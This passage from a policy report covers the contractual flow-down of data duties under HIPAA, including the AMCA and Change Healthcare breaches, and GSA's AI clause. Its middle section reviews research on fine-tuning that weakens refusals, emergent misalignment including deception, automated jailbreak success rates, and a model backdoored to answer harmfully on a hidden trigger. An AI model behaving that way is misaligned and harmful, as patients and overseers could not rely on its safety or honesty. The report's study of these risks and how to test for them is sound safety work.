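Until 2009 these duties reached business associates only through contracts. HHS could penalise a hospital but had no direct authority over the hospital's billing firm. That year Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which made business associates directly liable for certain violations. HHS added this liability to its regulations in the 2013 Omnibus Rule and extended it to subcontractors, "no matter how far 'down the chain' the information flows".

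A company becomes a business associate by what it does, whether or not it has signed a contract. Suppose a billing firm hires a shredding company but forgets to sign a business associate agreement with it, and the shredding company leaves patients' bills in an open skip. Under the Omnibus Rule, HHS can penalise the shredding company for its handling of the bills and the billing firm for the missing agreement. If contracts were the only means of enforcement, the hospital could pursue the billing firm, but nobody could pursue the shredding company because it had signed no agreement.

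Direct liability also helps when the firm in the middle doesn't want to enforce its contract or has gone out of business, because HHS can act against the subcontractor without that firm's cooperation. Unlike the machine shop in the defense example, a medical subcontractor owes its main security duties to the regulator as well as to its customer.

HHS cannot enforce every term of the agreement in this way, however.

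| Duty of the business associate | Can HHS penalise it directly? |
|---|---|
| Use and disclose information only as its agreement or the law allows | Yes |
| Meet HIPAA's security requirements | Yes |
| Report a breach to the organisation above it | Yes |
| Give HHS the information it needs for an investigation | Yes |
| Correct a patient's record | No, the customer must enforce the agreement |
| Send out an insurer's privacy notices on its behalf | No, and the insurer remains answerable to HHS |

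Several commenters on the rule asked why they still needed agreements. HHS replied that a business associate's liability depends partly on what its agreement allows, so without one there would be little to measure its conduct against. The agreement also covers the duties that HHS cannot enforce directly, and makes clear to the company that it is a business associate. A company three tiers from a hospital may not otherwise realise that the files on its servers are medical records.

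Many commenters opposed extending liability to subcontractors. They argued that Congress had not authorised it, that hospitals would start demanding contracts with every subcontractor or forbid subcontracting, and that companies would leave the health sector. HHS answered that limiting liability to direct contractors would let a business associate escape responsibility by subcontracting the work. This is a strong argument, since the records are just as sensitive in the subcontractor's hands. HHS also noted that the commenters had offered no direct evidence that the practical problems they feared would occur.

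HHS expected the change to be cheap. It estimated that 200,000 to 400,000 business associates would together spend $22.6 million to $113 million to comply fully with the security requirements. That is $113 to $283 each, which is plausible only if nearly all of them were already doing most of what they had promised.

Commenters on the Omnibus Rule asked whether "satisfactory assurance" meant that a hospital had to confirm that its business associate had proper controls in place. HHS said that a written contract with the required terms was enough and left anything further to the parties, which makes the assurance close to an attestation.

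A hospital that learns of a pattern of violations by its business associate must take reasonable steps to end it, and must terminate the contract if those steps fail and termination is feasible. The business associate has the same duty towards its subcontractors. But the duty applies only once an organisation knows of the violations, so one that never asks about compliance is less likely to trigger it.

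Patients gained no right to sue under HIPAA either. They have to rely on state law, usually by claiming negligence.

### The AMCA breach

American Medical Collection Agency (AMCA) collected small medical debts, mostly for laboratories. An intruder had access to its systems from August 1, 2018, to March 30, 2019. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel, Coalition Announce Multistate Settlement with American Medical Collection Agency* (2021), AMCA failed to detect the intrusion despite warnings from the banks that processed its payments. The intruder could collect Social Security numbers, card details and, in some cases, the names of medical tests.

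One of the laboratories, Quest Diagnostics, had no direct contract with AMCA in this arrangement. Quest had hired Optum360 (the first tier) to handle billing, and Optum360 used AMCA (the second tier) to collect unpaid bills.

AMCA first notified Quest and Optum360 on May 14, 2019. Its letter gave no details of the incident or the data involved, according to a Quest Q&A posted by Wichita State University (2019). On May 31, AMCA said that about 11.9 million Quest patients were on the affected system. In a June 3 statement, Quest Diagnostics (2019) said that AMCA had still not told it which patients were affected or what information about them was involved, and that Quest had been unable to verify what AMCA had said.

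According to court papers, AMCA discovered the breach in March, so at least 44 days passed before it sent that first letter. This may have been within the 60-day limit, but if the banks' warnings should have alerted a diligent company earlier, the 60 days also began earlier. Either way, Quest was responsible for notifying its patients, and for the first weeks it relied entirely on a company two tiers away.

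AMCA filed for bankruptcy on June 17, two weeks after it began mailing notices to over 7 million people. It spent more than $3.8 million on the mailing and another $400,000 on IT consultants. Its chief executive lent it $2.5 million towards the costs, according to HIPAA Journal. BenefitsPRO's *Debt collector in health care data back goes bankrupt* (2019) reports that its four largest clients left.

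A coalition of 41 attorneys general then pursued AMCA directly and settled for $21 million. AMCA could not pay, so they suspended the payment on the condition that the company complied with certain terms of the settlement. Direct liability removes the problem of privity, but regulators still can't collect money that a company doesn't have. AMCA was a small debt collector with data on more than 20 million people, and no rule required it to have the funds or insurance to cover a breach of that size.

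Patients also sued the laboratories. Labcorp, another AMCA client, agreed to pay $35 million to settle a class action while denying the allegations. Hughes reports in *Labcorp reaches $35M settlement over American Medical Collection Agency breach* that patients could claim up to $5,000 for documented losses, or $50 without proof. With more than 10 million Labcorp patients affected, the fund comes to less than $3.50 each before legal costs, so it can pay these amounts only if most patients don't claim. Litigation against Quest continued after Labcorp settled, according to *$35M Labcorp Settlement Reached in Lawsuit Over American Medical Collection Agency*.

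In September 2026, more than seven years after the breach, Labcorp also settled for $2.3 million with 44 attorneys general, who contended that it should have done more to oversee AMCA. The breach affected 27.5 million people across all of AMCA's clients, according to *Labcorp to overhaul data security practices, pay $2.3 million fine* (Smalley, 2026). The payment is small for a company of Labcorp's size, but the other terms are demanding. Labcorp must limit the data it shares with vendors, obtain regular audits from its debt collectors, and begin requiring them to keep its data separate from other clients' data.

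HIPAA's rules do not require a laboratory to obtain such audits, and the standard agreement does not include them, so the attorneys general secured them by settlement. Limiting the data sent to the collector may be the most useful of the settlement terms. A collector needs a patient's name, address and balance but rarely needs to know which test the patient had, and withholding that information prevents an intruder from stealing it from the collector. HIPAA already requires business associates to limit their use of information to the minimum necessary, but this evidently did not keep test names and diagnostic codes off AMCA's system.

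### The Change Healthcare attack

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurance group UnitedHealth, runs a clearinghouse that passes claims and payments between providers and insurers. Before the attack, it processed about 15 billion transactions a year and handled data connected to roughly one in three US patient records. As a clearinghouse, Change was a covered entity, but it was also a business associate of thousands of hospitals, practices and insurers.

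Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, described the attack to Congress in May 2024. On February 12 the attackers used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multifactor authentication. They moved through Change's systems, copied data and, nine days later, encrypted the systems with ransomware. UnitedHealth disconnected Change to stop the attack from spreading and paid a ransom of $22 million.

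With Change offline, many providers could not submit claims or check a patient's insurance. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94% reported financial harm and 74% a direct effect on patient care. The association represents hospitals that wanted financial help, which may have influenced the answers, but the disruption was plainly national.

Change was slow to give notice. It began notifying its customers on June 20, 120 days after the ransomware struck, and started writing to patients in late July. Its count of the people affected rose from 100 million in October 2024 to about 190 million in January 2025 and 192.7 million that summer. HHS told providers they could delegate the patient notices to Change. This was sensible, since a patient might otherwise have received the same news from a doctor, a pharmacy and an insurer.

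The attack exposed the sector's dependence on Change, which a chain of sound contracts would not have removed. Each business associate agreement protects only one customer's records. None of Change's customers could see how much of the sector depended on the company, and an individual clinic could not realistically have inspected its portals. The duty to terminate a contract after unresolved violations would have helped little, because HHS's rule requires this only where feasible, and many customers had no substitute ready. Brown's warning about errors in foundation models describes the same kind of dependence.

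Change had an owner that could absorb the loss. UnitedHealth estimated that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024, and it lent billions of dollars to providers whose income had stopped. UnitedHealth's finances protected patients and clinics better than contracts had protected AMCA's clients, but this was luck, because HIPAA does not require a business associate to have a parent company that can cover its losses.

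### Enforcement against business associates

Business associates now account for a large part of the harm from health data breaches. The attack on Change Healthcare affected 192.7 million people, about two-thirds of all those counted in the large breaches reported to HHS for 2024, so business associates' share that year was at least that high. One exceptional attack dominates the figure, and the totals count a person again for each separate breach, so it isn't a reliable guide to the normal share. The attack still shows how much of the country's health data can be held by a company that most patients have never heard of.

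HHS's penalties have been small by comparison. Its first settlement with a business associate came in 2016, when Catholic Health Care Services of the Archdiocese of Philadelphia paid $650,000 after the theft of an unencrypted phone with data on 412 nursing home residents. In May 2019 HHS announced that another business associate, Medical Informatics Engineering, would pay $100,000 for exposing the records of about 3.5 million people, or roughly 3 cents per person. The next day HHS published a fact sheet listing the violations for which business associates are directly liable. ZwillGen's *10 Ways a Business Associate Can Trigger HIPAA Enforcement* (2019) suggested that the settlement may be a sign of more to come.

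CHSPSC, which provided services to a hospital chain, paid $2.3 million in 2020. The FBI had warned it in April 2014 that hackers were in its systems, and the hackers kept taking data until August. The breach affected more than 6 million people.

The settlement most relevant to the flow-down of duties to subcontractors is the 2023 one with MedEvolve, a software firm serving medical practices. MedEvolve had left a server with data on 230,572 people open to the internet, and HHS's investigation also found that the firm had no business associate agreement with one of its subcontractors. MedEvolve paid $350,000 to settle. HHS learned that the agreement was missing only because it was already investigating a breach, and it has no routine inspection that would find other missing agreements.

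These cases confirm that HHS uses its power over business associates. But with only a few settlements of this size among what HHS counted as hundreds of thousands of business associates, a careless company has little reason to expect a penalty before something goes wrong. Losing its customers, as AMCA did, is probably the bigger threat.

### The proposed Security Rule

In January 2025, HHS proposed a stricter version of HIPAA's Security Rule, which governs electronic records. The existing rule lets organisations replace some measures, such as encryption, with a reasonable alternative if they document why. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*, the proposal would require encryption, multifactor authentication, segmented networks, and annual penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. The multifactor authentication requirement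 would have addressed the weakness the attackers used at Change.

The proposal would also require hospitals and insurers to obtain written verification, at least once every 12 months, that each of their business associates had deployed the required technical safeguards, as McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* explains. Business associates would have to obtain the same from their subcontractors. Someone with suitable expertise would analyse the company's systems, and someone with authority to act for the company would certify that the analysis was accurate. A business associate would also have to tell its customers within 24 hours of activating its emergency plans.

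This would improve on a contract signed once and filed away, because an expert would have to look at the systems each year and a named person would have to sign the result. But the expert could be the company's own employee, so AMCA, which ignored its banks' warnings, might well have certified itself in good faith. The verification would therefore be a better-documented attestation, not the outside certification that DoD planned for its more sensitive suppliers.

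Cost was the main objection. Paubox's *HHS regulatory agenda sets 2026 timeline for HIPAA updates* reports that opponents called on HHS to withdraw the proposal, citing the government's own estimate that it would cost roughly $9 billion in the first year. That is at least 40 times what HHS expected the whole Omnibus Rule to cost in its first year. A small clinic with little IT staff would struggle to pay its share, although the estimate covers all the new security measures, not just the yearly verification.

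The EHR Association represents companies that make electronic health record software. Its *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) objects that the proposal requires encryption consistent with "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations", without naming the standards or the sources. The association has an interest in a lighter rule because its members would have to comply, but the complaint is fair. A hospital and its cloud company could each follow a respectable source and still disagree about whether the cloud company complied. HHS could name a standard, as DoD did, and update the reference from time to time.

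In 2026 HHS pushed back the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and moved it from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The law firm takes the new date as a sign that HHS has not given up on the rule, though such dates are only projections. Troutman Pepper Locke thinks HHS is more likely to issue a revised or consolidated version than the rule as proposed. In *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), the EHR Association welcomes the extra time to get the rule right but accepts that the delay has drawbacks.

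HHS finished a separate update to HIPAA's Privacy Rule in November 2026. Hughes (2026) reports in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* that the update is meant to get patients their records faster and sets rules for sharing health data with apps. The existing Security Rule remains in force, and a signed agreement still counts as satisfactory assurance.

### AI developers' agreements

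An AI developer that processes patient records for a hospital is a business associate like any other. If it processes them for the hospital's software vendor instead, it is a subcontractor with the same duties. If a cloud company runs the model and the developer's staff and systems never receive the records, the cloud company needs a business associate agreement but the developer does not. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sign agreements that cover AI services on their clouds.

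OpenAI and Anthropic also sign business associate agreements, but only for some products. Under the terms OpenAI published in 2025, its agreement for developers using its API covered only services that could run with zero data retention, meaning that OpenAI did not keep requests and replies after processing them. OpenAI also offered agreements to large organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise, but not for personal accounts. Anthropic offered agreements to business customers but excluded its consumer plans. In January 2026 both companies launched products for healthcare organisations that customers could use under such an agreement.

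Agreements cover specific products, so if a nurse pastes a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account, no agreement covers the disclosure, even if the account uses the same model as the hospital's approved tool. The hospital may then have broken the law. When patients paste in their own records, the developer is working for them and not for the hospital, so HIPAA generally does not apply to the developer.

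This kind of agreement covers the data and almost nothing about the model. The required terms concern who may use the records, how the company secures them and what happens after a breach. HIPAA does not require a developer to promise accurate answers, notice of new versions or retesting after fine-tuning. The Security Rule protects the "integrity" of records, but this means preventing unauthorised changes to them. In the hospital example, a developer could meet every term of its agreement and still supply an update that rates chest pain as not urgent.

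HIPAA does require the software firm to return or destroy patient information when the contract ends, and fine-tuning also makes this duty harder to meet. Language models can memorise and reproduce passages from their training data, so a model fine-tuned on triage records may still contain some of them after the firm deletes its copies. Destroying that information could mean deleting the fine-tuned model or training it again without the records. If neither is feasible, the agreement's protections must continue to cover whatever remains for as long as the firm keeps the weights.

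## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety behaviour

Defense and health contracts pass the duty to protect data down the chain almost unchanged. A duty about a model's behaviour is harder to pass down, because the next firm can change that behaviour. In the hospital example, the developer may have tested its model thoroughly for dangerous advice. The software firm then fine-tunes it on old triage records, so the hospital uses a model the developer has never tested.

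### How further training changes earlier behaviour

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, and then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights further, using new data. For each example in that data, the training software calculates −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the example's answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total across examples. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, that example's contribution falls from about 2.3 to 0.7.

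The total error covers only the new examples. If none of the triage records contains a request the model should refuse, the total does not measure whether the model still refuses such requests. An adjustment that improves the triage answers therefore lowers the total even if it also makes the model more likely to explain how to misuse a prescription drug.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a fine-tuned model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises research that traces refusals to a small part of the model's internal structure, which fine-tuning can overwrite. It adds that other researchers dispute this because they found safety and ability too entangled to separate neatly. If they are right,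 repairs that target only the safety-related weights may not work well.

### Weaker refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 scored the replies for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the worst score.

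| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The losses were uneven, with refusals of requests about malware and fraud weakening more than most. Both models are now long out of date, but the problem remains. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged safety.

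Studies of medical models are closer to what the software firm would do. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety in multi-turn conversations, compared two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with their medical versions. The smaller model scored 5.60 for safety and its medical version scored 4.50. The gap was wider for the larger model.

Fine-tuning a model for medical use can preserve its safety or even improve it. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several families of medical models with the general models they were based on. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original, whereas Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the label "medical" how fine-tuning has affected a model's safety.

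Most patients who use a triage tool ask for nothing harmful, so harmful requests are only part of the risk. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave seven models 240 clinical cases, first in tidy form and then with the noise, distress or contradictions of real consultations. In one kind of case, the patient denies drinking although the blood tests point to alcohol. Medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B abandoned 14 of its 28 correct judgements (50%) when the patient contradicted the evidence, compared with 27% for the original model. It also changed more of its correct judgements about which problem was most urgent (29%, compared with 21%). A test that used only tidy cases would have missed this difference, though its size is uncertain because it comes from few cases and a single pair of models.

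Measured refusal rates also depend on the test. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a publicly available medical version of Llama 2 refused all 100 harmful requests in plain wording, but that an automated attack that searches for ways round refusals succeeded 31% of the time. A fine-tuner that tried only the plain requests could honestly report a perfect score without having found this weakness.

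### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also cause misbehaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But when asked eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it also gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% when they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

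Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intention implied by the examples matters more than the code. The affected models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a refusal test like the one Qi and colleagues used could have missed the change.

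A respectable software firm might train its product on bad advice without realising it. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and that the models then gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to rate about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors in HealthCareMagic-100k, a dataset that developers use to train medical chatbots. Only 27.68% of the doctors' answers counted as relatively safe. A low rating does not always mean that the advice was wrong, because the rating rules also penalise faults such as overconfident diagnosis. Still, a firm could be mistaken in assuming that real doctors' answers are safe to train on.

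Attempts to repeat the insecure-code result have had mixed success. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also note that the original team picked its eight questions because they drew interesting answers, and that 48 questions chosen in advance produced misaligned answers 6% of the time instead of 20%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open-weight models in which the rate was well under 1%. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the effect is real but brittle, and can depend on details as minor as the length of the training answers.

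When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the study's general test. This is partly because the test covers harm and safety, which are close to what the models had just learned to be reckless about. Only 7 of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test.

The broadest comparison so far is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. Their score for each kind is the increase divided by the room there was for an increase:

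(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that gives deceptive answers 50% of the time before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards scores 0.5. Average scores across all the datasets and behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The scores showed no clear link with model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein did find one.

The two newest models changed least, which may mean that developers are getting better at making safety training last, but it is too early to rely on this. The fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which could explain its near-zero score. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, had a low average of 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception. An average can hide a large change in one behaviour, and that behaviour may be the one that matters for a triage tool.

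Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and broad misbehaviour hardly increased. This is the most useful result for honest fine-tuners. Good training data seems to protect strongly against emergent misalignment, though Qi and colleagues' results show that it does not reliably preserve refusals.

Researchers do not agree on the cause. One theory is that the model already has an internal representation of a malicious character, which bad examples strengthen and unrelated questions then bring out. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that one team found similar patterns of internal activity in separately fine-tuned models, and reduced the misbehaviour in one model by using a pattern from another. But nobody can yet predict from a dataset and a model how much a fine-tuning run will change safety behaviour, so fine-tuners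 have to measure it.

### What reduces the loss

The simplest precaution is to screen the training data. OpenAI did this for its fine-tuning service in 2023, but its filter flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harm score, so better screening was possible then. But no content filter would have prevented the loss of safety from fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, because those datasets contain nothing objectionable.

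Screened training examples can also pass on misalignment from the model that wrote them. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. A software firm that uses one model to write training examples for another therefore needs to know how the first model behaves, as well as what the examples contain.

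Another precaution is to mix safety examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, into the training data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset alone, its rate of the most harmful replies was 31.8%. The rate was 21.8% with 250 safety examples added, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. Adding more examples soon stopped helping, and the rate stayed far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

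Shi and colleagues got better results with safety examples written for the medical setting. They had an AI model rewrite unsafe answers from the patient dataset, had clinicians review 25,000 of the rewrites, and used a program to select further examples from a second pool. They varied how often training drew on this safety data instead of the unscreened data. The safe-answer rates below come from a test of risks to patients, and the medical scores come from a separate test of answer quality.

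| Share of safety data | Llama-3.1-8B: safe answers | Llama-3.1-8B: medical score | Qwen3-8B: safe answers | Qwen3-8B: medical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 19.9% | 69.7% | 33.5% |
| Half | 55.6% | 21.3% | 78.5% | 34.2% |
| All | 74.7% | 19.8% | 86.3% | 33.0% |

Adding safety data improved both the safety and medical scores up to the halfway point. Beyond that, the models became safer but their medical scores fell slightly. For a tool that patients will use, the added safety is worth the small medical loss, but even with the best mixture, Llama gave unsafe answers to a quarter of the test questions.

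Selection and training together took only 7.3 to 8.4 hours on a single graphics card. The main expense is the clinicians' time, since reviewing 25,000 answers at one minute each takes about 417 hours. A developer or trade body could pay for such a dataset once and share it with many fine-tuners.

Stopping training early or lowering the learning rate can also reduce misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task and was not yet misaligned. For GPT-4o, they cut the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, because their Qwen model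 was still improving at coding after misalignment appeared. Stopping early also failed for the reckless medical advice, where no copy learned 90% of the task without becoming misaligned, so a firm with bad medical data should fix the data.

Some of these options depend on the host. In 2023, customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service could choose only how many times the training went through their data. Such limits prevent careless settings, such as the high learning rates that Qi and colleagues found generally worsened the damage to Llama 2. But Schreiber and Goldstein note that closed services like OpenAI's do not give customers copies of the model saved during training, so a customer cannot go back to a safer one. They recommend that hosts provide these copies and tools for monitoring alignment. Qi and colleagues proposed that hosts add safety examples to every customer's data and test every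 finished model before releasing it.

A firm can also try to repair a model after fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues take the internal pattern associated with refusal in the original model and strengthen it in the fine-tuned one, without further training. An early version of the method reduced the success rate of the automated attack on the medical Llama 2 model from 31% to 4%, but the success rate of a milder attack rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. The method requires access to both models' weights, which a firm that fine-tunes through a host's service doesn't have.

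Fixes need testing too, because some may only hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work in which three common fixes reduced misbehaviour overall, but some misbehaviour still appeared in particular contexts, including harmless ones.

### What a developer can promise and a fine-tuner must test

A developer can truthfully promise that a named version of its model, with stated settings, achieved certain results on certain tests, but not that the software firm's version will achieve them too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) observes that developers probably cannot predict the risks of every possible modification, while fine-tuners may lack the access or information to identify the risks they have created. A contract that simply passes the developer's safety warranty down to the hospital would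 therefore cover the version the developer tested, not the one the hospital uses.

A developer or host that runs the fine-tuning itself can promise more. It can agree to screen the data, keep the learning rate within limits, run its standard safety tests on the finished model and withhold the model if it fails. These promises cover only the firm's own actions, so it can keep them without knowing anything about triage.

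The software firm has to do the rest. Seth and colleagues argue that the firm that did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the loss. It should run the same tests on the original and fine-tuned models, because a score for the fine-tuned model alone does not show what changed. On the evidence so far, a patient-facing triage tool would need at least the following.

| Test | What it can reveal |
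|---|---|
| Harmful requests, in plain wording and under automated attack | Weaker refusals, including those that hold only against plain wording |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | Excessive refusals, such as turning away a parent whose child has swallowed tablets |
| Open questions unrelated to triage, with a separate score for each behaviour | Deception or other misbehaviour that an average would hide |
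| Realistic cases with noise, distress and contradictions | Wrong urgency levels that tidy cases miss |
| Medical knowledge and instruction-following | A general loss of ability |

The firm should run these tests with the product's real system prompt and answer format. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when the test questions resembled the training data in form, so a generic chat test could understate the problem.

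A safety test needs enough questions and repeated runs. With 30 requests in a category, as in Qi and colleagues' test, one extra failure changes the result by more than three percentage points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning makes safety test results less consistent, so one good run is weak evidence that a model is safe.

The developer can make this testing much cheaper by supplying its test questions, scoring rules and original results. If it worries that a customer will train on the questions to get a better score, the host could keep them private and run the test for the customer. The contract should specify who will repair a model that fails, because the software firm may find the fault while the host has the only copy of the weights.

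Small changes should not be exempt from retesting. If fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can seriously damage a model's safety, the amount of data or computing power used is a poor guide to how much its safety has changed. The EU nevertheless uses a computing threshold to decide when a modifier takes on a developer's duties. A safer rule would require at least a short version of the safety tests after any change to the weights, and the full set if scores drop significantly.

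Even the full set can miss deliberate deception. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave the most harmful kind of reply to only 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the requests included a hidden trigger. An outside assessor who doubts a fine-tuner's honesty would have to examine the fine-tuner's training data and records as well as the finished model.

Fine-tuning on the same data can affect two models very differently, so when the developer replaces its model, earlier results do not apply to the new one. The software firm's contract should therefore require the host to keep the old version available until the firm has fine-tuned and tested the new one, including any review by clinicians.

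## The US government's contract clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which other US federal agencies buy goods and services, including software. In 2026 it wrote a clause, number 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulations, for purchases of large language models and products built on them. The clause follows the pattern of DoD's cybersecurity clause but, unlike that clause and HIPAA, also includes some duties about how the model behaves.

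GSA published a draft in March, a heavily revised draft in June, and a final text that took effect on October 19. Both revisions changed the rule for which of the contractor's suppliers the duties apply to. To compare the versions, suppose a federal veterans' hospital buys the triage tool from the earlier example. The health-software firm is now the prime contractor, the host is its supplier, and the developer is the host's supplier.

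### The March draft

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined a "Service Provider" as any entity outside the contract that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system". Paragraph (c) made the contractor responsible for each provider's compliance with the clause. The definition included providers that were not subcontractors, so the software firm would have been responsible to the government for both the host's and the developer's compliance, even though it had no contract with the developer.

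The draft had no flow-down paragraph listing the terms that the contractor had to put into its suppliers' contracts. The software firm would have had to work out these terms itself and then persuade a much larger host to accept them. For example, the draft required suppliers to log every time a person looked at government data, and to let the government see the log. If the host refused, the firm would have had to either give up the sale or promise something it could not deliver.

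The draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and prohibited the system from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". It said this did not require retraining the model. But developers train many refusals into a model, so the software firm could have switched off its own filters and still sold a product that refused requests. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft appeared soon after the government had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a dispute over similar "all lawful purposes" wording.

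GSA also wanted contractors to use only "American AI Systems", meaning those "developed and produced in the United States". Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the draft didn't explain what counted as "produced", which would cause problems for systems built with global data or open-source components.

Lawyers warned that the terms could drive suppliers away. Under the draft, the government would own any improvements contractors derived from its data, and Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* argued that AI companies with little federal revenue might find such terms uneconomic. If the leading providers left, agencies would have to buy from less capable ones. This was a prediction, but a developer that sells the same model to everyone on standard terms has little reason to rewrite those terms for one customer's subcontractors.

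GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and left the clause out of the contract update it had planned for the spring, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

### The June draft and the four roles

In June, GSA renamed the clause "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems" and revised its text. The revised draft dropped the sweeping licence. It also protected contractors' trade secrets and earlier work, capped what they would owe if the government had to remove a failed system, and gave them written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The draft replaced the outright ban on foreign AI with a risk-based check on foreign ownership, which PSC (2026), an association of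 government contractors, welcomed.

GSA also replaced the catch-all "Service Provider" with four roles, which PubKGroup, a procurement news service, lists as developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Each role had its own flow-down supplement, and the contractor had to pass the relevant duties to any subcontractor that filled the role. The contractor could use subcontractors' attestations as evidence that they complied. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the duties had to flow down through the whole supply chain.

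Dividing duties by role is attractive because a developer can describe how it trained a model and an operator can produce access logs, but neither can easily do the other's job. But firms do not stay within one role. The software firm in the example builds the model into a product, which looks like integration, and fine-tunes it, which looks like development. It would have had to decide which supplement applied to it, or accept both.

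The roles also covered firms that had no dealings with the government. GSA received more than 75 comments, and many of the objections concerned open and third-party models, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Nvidia, a chip maker that also publishes open models, complained that the publisher of an open model would have duties over government data it might never receive. Such a publisher could not comply, so agencies in effect could not buy products built on its model. PSC also called the flow-down to open-weight developers unworkable.

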